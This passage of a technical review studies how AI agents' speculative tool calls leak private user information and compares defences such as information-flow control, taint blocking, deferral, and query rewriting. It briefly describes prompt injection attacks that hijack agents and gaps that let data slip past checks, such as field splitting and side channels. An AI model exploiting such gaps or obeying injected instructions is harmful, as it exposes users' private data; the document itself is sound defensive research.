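Both defences still beat unrestricted speculation at the highest error rate, though by much less than before. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that plausible errors do not change the ranking. This holds for both defences' advantage over unrestricted speculation, but the order of the two defences is less certain. The local substitute leaked less than the other defence at a 5% error rate but more at 10% and 20%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

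The comparison can survive errors that the theorem cannot because the two make different kinds of claim. The comparison concerns averages. Unrestricted speculation ignores labels, so wrong ones hardly affect its score. Under rewriting, each wrong label releases one call in full, but the other calls still go out in general terms, so the average stays lower. The theorem, by contrast, covers every call, and one missed label is enough to break it. If a labeller misses a share *p* of sensitive calls, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of eight gets through is

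1 − (1 − p)⁸

With about eight early calls per task, as in these experiments, a 5% error rate would produce at least one error in 34% of tasks, and a 20% error rate would do so in 83%. Most of these errors would not lead the attacker to the topic, so the recovery rates in the table are much lower.

Random errors are also less harmful than a real labeller's errors, because a real labeller makes the same mistake repeatedly. If it always overlooked searches about housing, it would expose nearly every user with a lease problem while its average score stayed respectable.

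### Tracking where data came from

A runtime can also decide what to release through *information-flow control*, which doesn't require judging the wording of each query. It labels data at its source, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before the data reaches a recipient.

Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains the idea with emails. Suppose Alex's agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. A summary of both gets the label

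{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the first email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the summary.

A runtime check doesn't rely on the model's judgement at the moment of sending. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that labels records by their owner and checks every call that writes or shares something, even if the model has ignored its privacy instructions. In tests against people who try to coax secrets out of an assistant, FlowSeal kept leakage between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items. The agent still completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences tested. FlowSeal would check an outside search only if the designers classed searching as sharing.

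*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, the best-known system of this kind for agents. Each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for whether it came from a trusted source. The model's output gets the strictest combination of the labels on everything the model read, because nobody can tell which parts influenced the output. Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it may read it. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) that FIDES had become part of its Agent Framework.

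FIDES checks calls before the agent sends them, but Costa and colleagues designed it to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email to take over the agent. With suitable rules, it stopped every such attack in AgentDojo. The lease question involves no attacker. The user's message is trusted and, by default, public, so a loan query based on that message alone is also trusted and public, and it passes both rules.

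Stricter labels on the user's message would not always help. *SPIDES* (2026) applies similar rules to agents that use a web browser. If nothing untrusted influenced a call, SPIDES lets the data go to any destination, even one without permission to read it, on the reasoning that no attacker could have caused the disclosure. That rule makes sense if attackers are the only danger, but an uncompromised agent can also send a ghost call by guessing wrong.

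Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only data that moves directly into a call, not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes, their order or their timing. They accept this limit because a rule that closed those channels too would forbid most outside calls once the agent had read anything confidential. The gap is serious for ghost calls because the destination alone can reveal sensitive information.

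### Blocking calls by label

Mohammadi and colleagues tested four policies that use labels to decide whether to release a call. Refusal stops every call that the labeller marks as sensitive. Taint blocking marks sensitive material at its source and stops calls that contain it, and field-level taint does the same for each argument separately. The fourth policy, which they modelled on FIDES, sorts data into types, such as medical, legal and financial, and keeps a table of the types that each destination may accept.

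These are the results on the 150 replayed tasks. No other study has tested these policies on ghost calls.

| Policy | Recovery rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES-style | 0.131 | 0.100–0.162 |
| Unrestricted speculation | 0.104 | 0.076–0.133 |
| No-speculation baseline | 0.080 | 0.056–0.107 |
| Refusal | 0.078 | 0.053–0.104 |
| Taint blocking | 0.078 | 0.053–0.102 |
| Field-level taint | 0.071 | 0.049–0.096 |

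Refusal and both kinds of taint blocking were close to the no-speculation baseline, which suggests that they removed most of what speculation had added. But the evidence is weak because speculation added so little on these tasks. Compared with unrestricted speculation, the p-values were 0.043 for refusal, 0.065 for taint blocking and 0.017 for field-level taint. With eleven policies in the comparison, a cautious threshold would be about 0.005, and only rewriting and the local substitute fell below it.

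Results from the 30 tasks with a real planner support the same conclusion. Unrestricted speculation scored 0.489, taint blocking 0.333 and refusal 0.311, against a baseline of 0.344. On the separate set about health, employment and finance, field-level taint did slightly worse than the simpler version (0.122 against 0.100), so tracking each argument separately has no clear benefit here.

Refusal improves privacy but gives up nearly all the early calls, and a refused call saves no time. In another run of the 150 tasks, in which the planner made fresh guesses for each policy, providers received an average of 8.17 calls per task under unrestricted speculation, 2.67 under taint blocking and 0.43 under refusal. In the fixed-plan test, refusing calls based only on their destination kept most of them but hardly reduced the leak. Recovery fell from 0.967 to 0.956, compared with 0.444 when the runtime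 also considered the arguments.

The FIDES-style policy fails because it approves the calls that reveal the user's topic. A legal database may accept legal data, so the policy allows a search for tenants' rights there, just as it allows a guessed question about a symptom to go to a health service. A query that fits its destination more closely is more likely to be allowed, and it also reveals more about the user. Taint blocking did better here because it is cruder and stops many of these calls. The FIDES-style policy's score is higher than unrestricted speculation's, but the intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show that the policy is worse than having no restrictions.

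This result depends on the table of accepted types, which Mohammadi and colleagues wrote themselves, and a stricter table would reduce leaks. If a search provider could accept only public data, the policy would stop both the ghost search for apartments and the committed search on tenants' rights, which the agent needs to answer the question. The two searches send the same kind of data to the same company and differ only in whether the agent has decided to use them, which a label on the data doesn't record.

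Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that careful labelling cannot replace the contract. That is fair for labels alone, but a system built on information-flow control could include a rule about timing. Costa and colleagues point out that their checks can also depend on the agent's past actions, so a designer could require that certain data leave only after the commit. This would be a form of deferral, much like line 3 of the contract. The system would still need a separate component to generalise a query before it leaves.

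Taint blocking can fail because language models rarely copy text word for word. "Current personal loan rates" shares no words with a question about leaving a lease early, so a filter that looks for matching words or a fixed list of sensitive terms can miss the connection. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor called NeuroTaint that compares meanings. It also tests for hidden influence by checking whether the agent would still have made the call without a given source. Cai, Wen and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios to test NeuroTaint, mostly about attacks through untrusted content. It scored an F1 of 0.928 on them, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

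NeuroTaint analyzes the log of a finished run, after the provider has already received the query. Running it before each call would delay every call. Its analysis averages 0.25 seconds per step, as long as the runtime in the lease example takes to send all three of its early calls.

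## What is gained and lost by holding calls until they are committed?

*Deferral* means holding an early call until the agent commits to it. The provider never receives an abandoned call, but a useful call is sent no sooner than it would be without speculation. Processor designers have worked with this trade-off for much longer than agent designers have.

### The precedent in processors

A processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. It holds back early writes until the prediction is confirmed but lets early reads run freely. Hooper and colleagues' read-only rule is based on this practice.

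The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploited those reads. The attacker makes the processor guess wrong, so that it reads a secret and uses it to choose which address to read next. The processor discards both reads, but the second has already brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and the attacker can work out the secret from what is there. Like a ghost call, the second read changes nothing and goes unused but still leaves a trace.

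The simplest defence delays every early instruction that might read a secret. *Speculative Taint Tracking (STT)*, by Yu, Yan and colleagues (2019), proposes a more selective one. The processor may read the secret early and do arithmetic on it, but it marks every value derived from the secret. It delays only instructions that could transmit a marked value, such as a read whose address depends on one, and lifts the delay as soon as the original read is no longer speculative. In simulations, this slowed programs by 8.5% or 14.5%, depending on the type of attack assumed. The simple defence's slowdowns were 4.7 and 18.8 times as large, respectively.

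The real slowdown may be much larger. Kvalsvik (2025), in *ShadowBinding*, built the scheme into the hardware design of an open-source processor and measured a slowdown of 34.5%, or 26.8% for an improved version. A cruder scheme, which withholds the result of every early read, slowed the processor by only 21.5%. Tracking the marked values added so much work to each clock cycle that it slowed the whole processor.

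Agents have more time for checks than processors do, because a simple check is very short compared with a tool call that takes seconds. The bigger difference is what counts as secret. STT protects only data that the processor reads during a guess, not data the program had already loaded properly. In the lease example, the private facts are in the user's message, which the agent read before it made any guesses. A direct copy of STT would therefore let the loan query through.

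An agent's version of this defense would have to treat the whole conversation as potentially secret. Calls that stay on the user's machine could run early, as arithmetic does in the processor, but any outside call that draws on the conversation, as nearly all do, would wait until it was committed.

### What to hold

A runtime can hold every outside call until the commit, only the calls that the agent probably won't need, or only the sensitive ones. A rule based on sensitivity can depend on either the tool or the arguments. The table applies these rules to the lease example, with invented estimates of how likely the agent is to commit to each call.

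| Early call | Estimate | Hold every outside call | Hold if estimate is below 0.7 | Hold tools that change something | Hold sensitive arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query to the loan-rates service | 0.8 | Held | Sent | Sent | Held |
| Search for apartments | 0.35 | Held | Held | Sent | Held |
| Search on tenants' rights | 0.8 | Held | Sent | Sent | Held |
| Search for a library's opening hours | 0.8 | Held | Sent | Sent | Sent |
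| Email giving the landlord notice | 0.8 | Held | Sent | Held | Held |

The last column assumes a labeller good enough to notice what a search for apartments implies.

Holding every outside call reduces leakage to the no-speculation baseline and needs neither labels nor estimates. Speculation can still save time if the slow tools are local. *TomasuLLM* describes a runtime for coding agents that blocks network sends from early calls. The runtime still finished 100 programming tasks 1.31 times as fast on average, because builds and tests can run on the user's own machine. An agent that spends its time on web searches would gain little under the same rule.

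### What counts as a commit

Deferral depends on the runtime knowing when the agent has made up its mind. Hooper and colleagues, whose voice agent lets read-only tools run early and holds the others, give the most explicit rule. The runtime releases the held calls when two conditions are met:

- The user has finished speaking.
- The model has stopped revising its plan. The runtime infers this when the model either writes a call with a higher number than any before it or pauses to wait for information.

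Even then, a call that needs another call's result waits for that result.

Each call has a number, which the model can also use to revise or remove the call. If the model writes a new call with the same number, the runtime replaces the old version. If the model removes a call, the runtime also cancels any calls that depended on it. When a held call is replaced or removed, the discarded version never leaves the system. If a read-only call has already run, the runtime can only discard the result and tell the model that it will not arrive.

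The same mechanism could protect privacy if a developer also added outside searches to the calls that are held. An agent could then replace a search for running shoes with one for hiking boots before either reached the shop. But the runtime's signals are only indirect evidence that the agent has committed to a call. A model may write call 3, which releases call 2, and then reconsider call 2.

Other runtimes use a looser definition. Liu and colleagues' runtime, for instance, accepts a whole chain of early steps after the main model confirms only the first, if the chain matches a pattern from past runs and passes some checks. Across 2,285 telecom tasks, 7,154 steps entered the agent's official history this way.

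The shortcut left results on those tasks unchanged. On AppWorld, a harder set of tasks involving everyday apps, completed tasks fell from 70 to 68 out of 168. The runtime used there rejects calls that it cannot undo or does not recognise, but this check is based on the function's name, not on what the call discloses.

If a runtime released held searches on the same terms, providers would receive some searches that the main model never chose. Those searches would count as committed, so they would not add to marginal exposure as Mohammadi and colleagues define it. A looser commit rule can therefore lower a deferral policy's measured exposure without keeping any more information private.

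### Holding the calls an agent probably won't need

The only measurements of deferral as a defence against ghost calls come from Mohammadi and colleagues. Their version, called Gate, holds an early call if the planner's estimate falls below a threshold. They replayed the same early calls for 150 tasks at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Recovery rate | 95% confidence interval | Calls per task that providers received |
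|---|---|---|---|
| None (unrestricted speculation) | 0.104 | 0.076–0.133 | 7.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.091–0.151 | 5.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.062–0.113 | 1.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.029–0.067 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.058 | 0.038–0.080 | 0.96 |

The lowest threshold withheld about a third of the calls from providers. Recovery rose slightly, but the rise is within the range of chance. A threshold of 0.5 withheld more than three quarters of the calls, yet the fall in recovery was still too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.29). The number of calls fell much faster than the leak, which suggests that the calls the planner rated as likely carried most of the information.

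Recovery fell clearly only at settings of 0.7 and 0.9, where Gate comes close to holding every call until it is committed. Of the eight early calls per task, the agent later committed to an average of about 0.9 calls, so a provider that received one call per task got hardly anything beyond what it would have received anyway.

The results for a threshold of 0.7 are also inconsistent. The table above gives 0.047 (21 successes in 450 trials), but the paper's main comparison of policies gives 0.080 (36 successes) for the same threshold and the same 150 tasks. The paper does not explain the difference. The attacker model's answers vary from run to run, but probably not by that much, because the allow-list and late scrubbing send exactly the same calls as unrestricted speculation and both matched its score of 0.104.

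The higher figure, 0.080, is more plausible. A gate that eventually sends every committed call should reveal about as much as an agent that sends only those calls, and the no-speculation baseline on these tasks is also 0.080. The scores of 0.047 and 0.058 are below that baseline. This could be chance, or the threshold test may have left out some held calls that the agent later committed to.

Results on two other sets of tasks fit this reading:

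| Tasks | Unrestricted speculation | Gate at 0.7 | No-speculation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tasks, main comparison | 0.104 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 30 tasks, real planner | 0.489 | 0.322 | 0.344 |
| 30 tasks on health, employment and finance | 0.256 | 0.044 | 0.067 |

In each case, deferral removed roughly what speculation had added. The score of 0.322 is worse than the others because the committed calls alone revealed the topic about a third of the time on those tasks, and deferral sends those calls unchanged. Deferral did not measurably harm the agent's answers. A language model judge rated 79% of the health, employment and finance tasks successful with Gate and 78% with unrestricted speculation.

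The right threshold depends on the planner. The planner in these tests overestimated the chance that its early calls would prove useful by a factor of two or three, so the true chance for a call it rated at 0.7 was probably much lower. An operator would have to find a suitable threshold by experiment and check it again after changing the model.

### Holding the tools that can do damage

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence threshold with a rule based on the tool, though to prevent damage rather than disclosure. Its system guesses a user's next call by looking up similar past calls. The simulations used streams of 400 calls to 21 tools, 14 of which could do irreversible harm, for example by transferring money or deleting a database table. The guess was always the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user wanted a different recipient or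 file.

| Policy | Harmful early actions | Harmless early calls |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 124 | 255 |
| Confidence gate, threshold 0.7 | 40 | 244 |
| Hold tools declared unsafe | 0 | 214 |

The result of zero harmful early actions was certain in advance, because the runtime never runs these tools early. In the simulation, the rule delayed about 41 correct calls per stream, one for every three harmful actions it prevented. That ratio depends on how often the simulated users changed their target. The rule also relies on developers declaring their tools correctly.

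The confidence gate failed because its score measures how closely a new request resembles an old one. For example, a request to pay a different person can look almost identical to last week's payment request. In replays of tool calls from a public benchmark, Song and colleagues found wrong guesses with similarity scores as high as 0.9995. A threshold of 0.9 let through 33% to 60% of the wrong guesses.

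Only part of this finding applies to privacy. Gate scores a call by the planner's own estimate of whether it will commit to it. That estimate is directly relevant to whether the call will become a ghost call, and raising the threshold did eventually reduce the leak. The planner's confidence is therefore more useful here than similarity was in SPECMEM.

But even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how much a call reveals. Suppose a call has a probability *p* of being committed and would do an amount of harm *h* if the agent abandoned it. The expected harm from sending it early is

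(1 − p) × h

As an invented example, suppose the loan query has a probability of 0.8 and a harm of 10, so its score is (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2. A search for a library's opening hours, with a probability of 0.35 and a harm of 1, scores (1 − 0.35) × 1 = 0.65. A threshold of 0.7 on probability alone would wrongly send the loan query and hold the library search.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that confidence and sensitivity were unrelated in their measurements, which would support keeping the two separate. The evidence is weak for arguments, because their labeller gave every argument the same sensitivity label, so the measurements could not have shown a relationship.

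Song and colleagues' remedy is harder to transfer because, like other rules that label whole tools, it treats every search alike. It would release both ghost calls in the lease example because they only read data. Song and colleagues describe privacy as a separate, complementary concern. A rule based on tools could still help with specialised services. For example, an operator could hold every call to the loan-rates service, because contacting the service already suggests what the user wants.

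For general search, the runtime has to check whether the arguments are sensitive. Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test a policy that holds only calls with sensitive arguments. Their refusal policy comes closest, but with their labeller it stopped nearly all early calls, not just the sensitive ones.

Still, holding too many calls seems to do less harm when the goal is privacy than it did in SPECMEM's simulation. On the 150 tasks, the agent abandoned nearly eight early calls for each one it used, so if a runtime held them all, the ghost calls it stopped would far outnumber the useful calls it delayed.

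### Undoing a change does not hide a request

Some runtimes treat an agent's work as a *transaction*, a group of actions that should take effect together or not at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with *Ghost Tool Calls*, gives the example of an agent booking a trip. Atomix reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email, which it could not take back, and notifies the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations and deletes the email.

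Holding calls until they were committed worked much better than undoing them afterwards. The researchers set up 500 cases in which an email should not go out, for example because the agent had abandoned that plan or a tool had failed. Atomix, which holds calls, sent none of the emails, while a runtime that relied on undoing actions sent 400. When the researchers deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300.

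Atomix protects privacy only for the calls it holds. The email's text stays inside the system until the commit, but the hotel receives the traveller's details at once and may keep them after the cancellation. According to the paper, providers see reversible actions before the commit, and cancelling does not undo this disclosure.

Atomix could hold a search in the same way as an email, but the agent would lose much more. The agent rarely needs anything back from an email, so it can carry on with other work while the email is queued. It runs a search only to get the result, which it can't have until the search is sent. Holding most calls that change something therefore does little harm, but holding a look-up removes most of the benefit of starting it early. Every tool in *Ghost Tool Calls* was a look-up, so the leaks there came from calls that are harder to hold.

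*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds some actions even longer, until the runtime has checked the whole task. It applies file changes to a shadow copy and puts outgoing actions in an "effect outbox". Suppose an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks routine, but Cordon records that the message derives from the secret and can stop it. Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows tested, while defences adapted from existing systems did so in 14.

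Whether Cordon would hold a web search depends on how the operator sets it up. Its definition of an outside effect includes network requests, but read-only operations can run immediately. A command that needs the network can also reach approved hosts through a proxy while the task is running. In either case, the search goes out before the final check. If the operator sent searches to the outbox instead, the agent might have to finish the task before it received the results it needed.

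Isolated copies have a similar limit. Discarding one undoes the file changes made by an early command, but not a request the command sent, so TomasuLLM also has to block network sends.

### Preparing a call without sending it

An agent can do some of the work for a held call before the commit. In Hooper and colleagues' design, the model has chosen the tool and filled in the arguments by the time the user stops speaking. TomasuLLM prepares some calls further. If a test has to wait for a service to restart, the runtime copies the working files in advance and holds only the test. A runtime could likewise check permissions for a held search and label its arguments, so that only the sending remains.

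None of this reveals anything to outsiders, provided the queue of held calls and its logs also stay inside the trusted system.

A runtime might also open the network connection early. Before a computer can send a query securely, it usually has to look up the provider's address, connect and agree on encryption keys, which takes several exchanges of messages. If the runtime completed these steps during the overlap window and held back only the query, the provider would know that the agent had connected but not what the user might ask.

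How much the connection reveals depends on the provider. Connecting to a general search engine reveals little, while connecting to a loan-rates service suggests that someone may want to borrow. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, an attacker who saw only the host, port, message sizes and timing identified the topic in 4% of trials, about the same as guessing. However, Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the host names in that test did not reveal the topic, whereas real ones sometimes do. Krishnan and Monrose showed how revealing real host names can be by reconstructing web searches from early address look-ups, which can expose a search even if the browser never opens the pages.

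Access tokens, the temporary credentials that some tools require, raise the same problem because fetching one early means sending a request, possibly to the provider itself. Under the contract Mohammadi and colleagues designed, the runtime therefore needs the monitor's approval before it requests a token.

A runtime could make early connections less revealing by opening the same ones in every session, whatever the user asks. The loan-rates service would then receive a connection from every user of the agent, so the connection alone would not single out the tenant. However, the runtime would have to maintain many unused connections, and the timing of a query would still reveal something to the service.

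## Can a call go out early with its sensitive values changed?

Holding a call until the commit keeps its contents private but usually loses the time speculation was meant to save. A runtime can instead change the sensitive values and send the call early. *Rewriting* replaces them with more general ones, such as a city in place of a street address. *Tokenising* replaces them with stand-ins that a trusted component can later exchange for the real values. With either method, the early call saves time only if its result is still useful when the agent requests the call with the real values.

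### Trimming a call to what the tool needs

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a program that rewrites tool calls just before they are sent. In its main example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and full street address, which strongly suggest that the user has cancer. The service needs only the city and the date.

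The program searches each call for sensitive items, using text patterns and a list of facilities and professions that imply something private. It then reads the tool's *schema*, the formal description of the arguments the tool accepts, to work out which fields the tool needs. Depending on the field, it applies one of four operations:

| Operation | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes an optional field | A weather call loses a note about a cardiology appointment |
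| Generalisation | Makes a value coarser | "1275 York Ave, NY 10065" becomes "New York, NY" |
| Substitution | Inserts an invented value in a valid format | A real email address becomes user@example.com |
| Truncation | Cuts off unneeded precision | A nine-digit US postcode becomes a five-digit one |

To measure the effect, Li and Xu give each call a *privacy cost*, which adds up the following product for every sensitive item found:

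sensitivity × exposure × necessity

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data-protection agreement. Necessity is 1 if the tool can do without the item and 0 if it can't. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, so the weather call's total score is 10. After the program shortens the location to "New York, NY", the total is zero.

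Calls like this one are common. Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) and found that 81–88% of the resulting calls contained at least one sensitive item the tool didn't need. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered this to 36–76%. Five of the requests led to leaks regardless of the instructions, including searches about addiction and bankruptcy, where the sensitive fact is what the user wants to look up.

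On 307 live calls from these models, the program cut the privacy cost by 81–92%, with a median delay of 1.77 milliseconds. An optional step uses a language model to judge whether each sensitive item is essential to the user's task. This step raised the reduction to 85–96% but added about 800 milliseconds per call.

Li and Xu tested only calls that the model had already decided to make, and their approach may suit speculative calls less well. For search tools, the program's main rule is to strip out identifiers, so the ghost search "available apartments near me" would probably go out unchanged. In the optional step, a model that judged the search by the user's question might strip out everything that made it worth sending, because nothing in an apartment search is essential to a question about a lease penalty.

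### What the 81–92% leaves out

The reduction covers only the items the program detected. Its patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and the rest would reach the provider without affecting the score. When the program also used a standard name-recognition tool, it found 73.9% but took 26 milliseconds longer.

The basic version also treats everything in a necessary field as necessary, so an email that needlessly mentions the sender's recent job loss gets a privacy-loss score of zero both before and after rewriting. The optional model check corrected this in all 21 email and message calls that Li and Xu tried.

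A rewritten call can also be valid without being useful. All 307 rewritten calls still fit their tools' schemas, but when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated tools, only 16 gave results equivalent to the original call's. The other four were map requests from which the program had removed the address the user wanted to find.

They also tried ten ways of disguising sensitive data, such as unusual encodings and look-alike letters. The program detected nine but missed *field splitting*, which divides a value between several fields so that no single field looks sensitive.

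A secret can also be spread over several calls. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a retailer's private documents and searches the web. Its first two queries are about the growth of the retailer's online traffic in 2020, and the third looks for something else that was 15%. An observer who sees all three can infer that traffic grew by 15%. A program that checks one call at a time could easily miss this, because "15%" reveals nothing by itself.

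### Rewriting speculative calls

Only Mohammadi and colleagues have tested rewriting on speculative calls. Their rewriting policy removes names from a query, widens any time range, and replaces phrases that reveal the user's intent. They compared it with *pattern-based redaction*, which scans free text for items such as phone numbers before the call is sent.

The table shows the attacker's recovery rate in five tests, the last of which uses the tasks modelled on a company's internal systems.

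| Tasks | Unrestricted speculation | Pattern-based redaction | Rewriting | No-speculation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, replayed calls | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| 30, real planner | 0.489 | 0.467 | 0.044 | 0.344 |
| 30 on health, employment and finance | 0.256 | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| 30, fixed plans | 0.967 | Not tested | 0.533 | 0.444 |
| 30, company systems | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.089 | Not reported |

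Redaction made little or no difference on the 150 replayed tasks. It scored slightly worse than no defence, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.31). The version tested was deliberately weak, because it skipped the structured fields that hold most arguments. A better version would catch more names and numbers, but it still wouldn't protect an argument such as "current personal loan rates", which contains neither.

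Rewriting, by contrast, reduced leakage in every test. In three of them, leakage fell well below the no-speculation baseline because the contract also rewrites committed calls. Even a perfect defence against ghost calls alone would only reduce leakage to the level of the committed calls. Part of the gain is therefore unrelated to speculation, and an agent that never speculated could get it too.

The 30 tasks with fixed plans allow a fairer comparison, because the committed call seems to have gone out unchanged under every policy. Even under the refusal policy, about one call per task went out, and the result matched the baseline exactly. With rewriting, the attacker named 48 of 90 topics, eight more than from the committed calls alone. Without a defence, ghost calls had added 47 correct answers, so rewriting prevented 39 of them. This is probably the best available estimate of how much rewriting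 reduces leakage from ghost calls, though the researchers wrote those calls for the experiment.

The rewriting policy also sent fewer calls, which must account for some of its success. When the planner made fresh guesses for each policy on the 150 tasks, providers received an average of 6.60 calls per task with rewriting, about a fifth fewer than with no defence. In a separate test on nine tasks, it refused 17% of calls.

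The tasks about health, employment and finance were a poor test of whether the vaguer results from a general query are good enough, because the agent's answers apparently depended little on what the tools returned. The language model judge rated 79% of the tasks successful with rewriting, the same share as with deferral, but all twelve policies scored between 77% and 83%, including one that answered calls from a local substitute.

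### Checks with real search engines and another set of tasks

Most of these tests used simulated tools, but Mohammadi and colleagues also sent real searches to Brave for nine tasks, once each. The attacker identified six of the nine topics with unrestricted speculation and four with rewriting. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a defence that still reveals four of nine topics is not strong.

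A larger check sent searches for 30 tasks to DuckDuckGo, three times each. Recovery was 0.489 with unrestricted speculation and 0.044 with rewriting. These figures and their confidence intervals match those from the 30 tasks with a real planner and simulated tools to three decimal places. The paper calls the two tests separate and doesn't comment on the match, which could be a coincidence. But if both results came from the same outgoing calls, the DuckDuckGo run adds no independent evidence, because the attacker sees what the agent sends, not what comes back.

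The DuckDuckGo run, which was designed to measure speed and used a smaller attacker model, gives somewhat better support. The recovery rate with rewriting was 0.100, about a quarter of the rate under unrestricted speculation and a third of the rate without speculation.

The AgentDojo test, in which the attacker could also answer "none", used tasks that Mohammadi and colleagues did not write themselves.

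| Policy | Sensitive topic named, when there was one | Sensitive topic named, when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted speculation | 0.750 | 0.327 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 0.846 | 0.308 |
| Rewriting | 0.000 | 0.058 |

Rewriting did very well here and made the attacker less likely to suspect neutral users. But the test was small, with about 20 sensitive tasks and a single run. The scores can't all be shares of the same 20 tasks (0.846 of 20 is 16.9), so the policies may have been tested on slightly different sets.

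The researchers also dropped 20 of the original 86 tasks because some policies could not finish them. Most were travel and banking requests with many required fields. According to the paper, redaction left some of those fields impossible to fill, while rewriting always supplied a value in a valid format.

### When an early result fits the real call

A low recovery rate is of little use if the runtime must discard the result. Many speculative systems, including those of Nichols et al. and Bai et al., reuse a result only if the early call is identical to the real one.

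Suppose a system like this rewrites "available apartments near me" as "housing information" and sends that early. If the agent then commits to the apartment search, the runtime finds no stored result for "available apartments near me" and has to send that query too. The user waits as long as they would have without speculation, and the provider receives both queries.

A runtime could avoid the mismatch by rewriting the committed call in the same way, as the contract already requires. Both calls then become "housing information", and the runtime finds the stored result. This works only if the rewriter gives the same output for the same query. The one Mohammadi and colleagues used paraphrases with some randomness, so a query could come out differently the second time unless the runtime saves the first version.

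Consistent rewriting might even produce more matches than unrestricted speculation, because it turns many specific queries into the same general one. Match rates have room to improve, especially in searches, where the agent can word the same request in many ways. In *Speculate While You Reason*, a small model trained to predict its own calls got the whole call right 52–58% of the time in search tasks and 68–72% in airline and retail tasks, which mostly involve looking up records. Nobody seems to have measured how much rewriting would change these figures.

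A match in wording still doesn't make the general result good enough. Let *q* be the call the agent really wants and *g* the general version, and write R(*q*) and R(*g*) for the results. The general call can replace the real one if the runtime can work out one result from the other on the user's own machine:

R(*q*) = f(R(*g*), *q*)

Here f is any local computation, and it may use the private details in *q* because they stay local. The weather request passes this test, but the lease question does not. The table shows both, with invented general queries and the timings from the earlier example, in which the runtime sends the early call after one second, the result takes four seconds, and the agent commits after six.

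| | Weather near the hospital | Penalty for leaving a lease |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will want | Forecast for the hospital's address | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" |
| What the runtime sends early | Forecast for New York | "advice for tenants" |
| What is ready after five seconds | The city's forecast | General guides to renting |
| What happens at the commit | Runtime uses the stored forecast | Runtime sends the full search |
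| Time saved | Four seconds | None |
| What the provider has if the agent drops the call | A query about New York's weather | A query about renting |

In the weather example, f doesn't need to change the result, because the city's forecast also applies to the hospital. In the lease example, no local computation can recover the answer, because a search engine returns only its top results, and those for "advice for tenants" may not mention penalties. The runtime could give the agent the general guides anyway, and the user would get a faster but worse answer.

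For some calls, changing the values hides only part of the sensitive information. For example, a runtime could request the whole table from a loan-rates service and pick out the right row locally, instead of asking for the rate on a particular sum. That hides the sum but still reveals to the service that someone is interested in borrowing.

When the runtime has to send the full query at the commit, rewriting is worse than deferral because it takes just as long and also sends the provider a vague early query. Rewriting is worthwhile only for tools where a general result is enough, and a developer can often identify these in advance. Li and Xu already ask developers to mark the minimum information each tool needs, and estimate that this takes 5–15 minutes per tool. A runtime could use these marks to decide which calls to generalise and send early and which to hold.

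An agent can also be trained to write less revealing queries, so that its early call needs no changes and can match the committed one exactly. Gurung and colleagues trained a small research agent with a penalty for queries that helped an attacker infer private facts. The share of tasks that leaked fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. Training for accuracy alone made the leaks worse. The study used ordinary searches rather than speculative ones, so it is unknown whether such an agent's guesses at its next query would reveal as little.

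### Stand-ins that a trusted component can reverse

Rewriting discards information, so the runtime often can't recover the specific result from the general one. Tokenising replaces each real value with a unique stand-in, which a trusted component can convert back to the original.

The simplest method replaces each sensitive value with a random token and records the pair in a table. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) uses new tokens for each session, and they contain no information about the original values. The table is the weak point because anyone who reads part of it recovers the values stored there.

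*Format-preserving encryption* needs no table. It uses a secret key to turn a value into another of the same form, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) applies it to values whose content doesn't affect a language model's answer, such as names and account numbers. The system needs to store only one short key per user, however many values it encrypts. But if the model's answer contains a number that was never encrypted, the system may "decrypt" that too and produce nonsense, unless it has the original prompt to check against.

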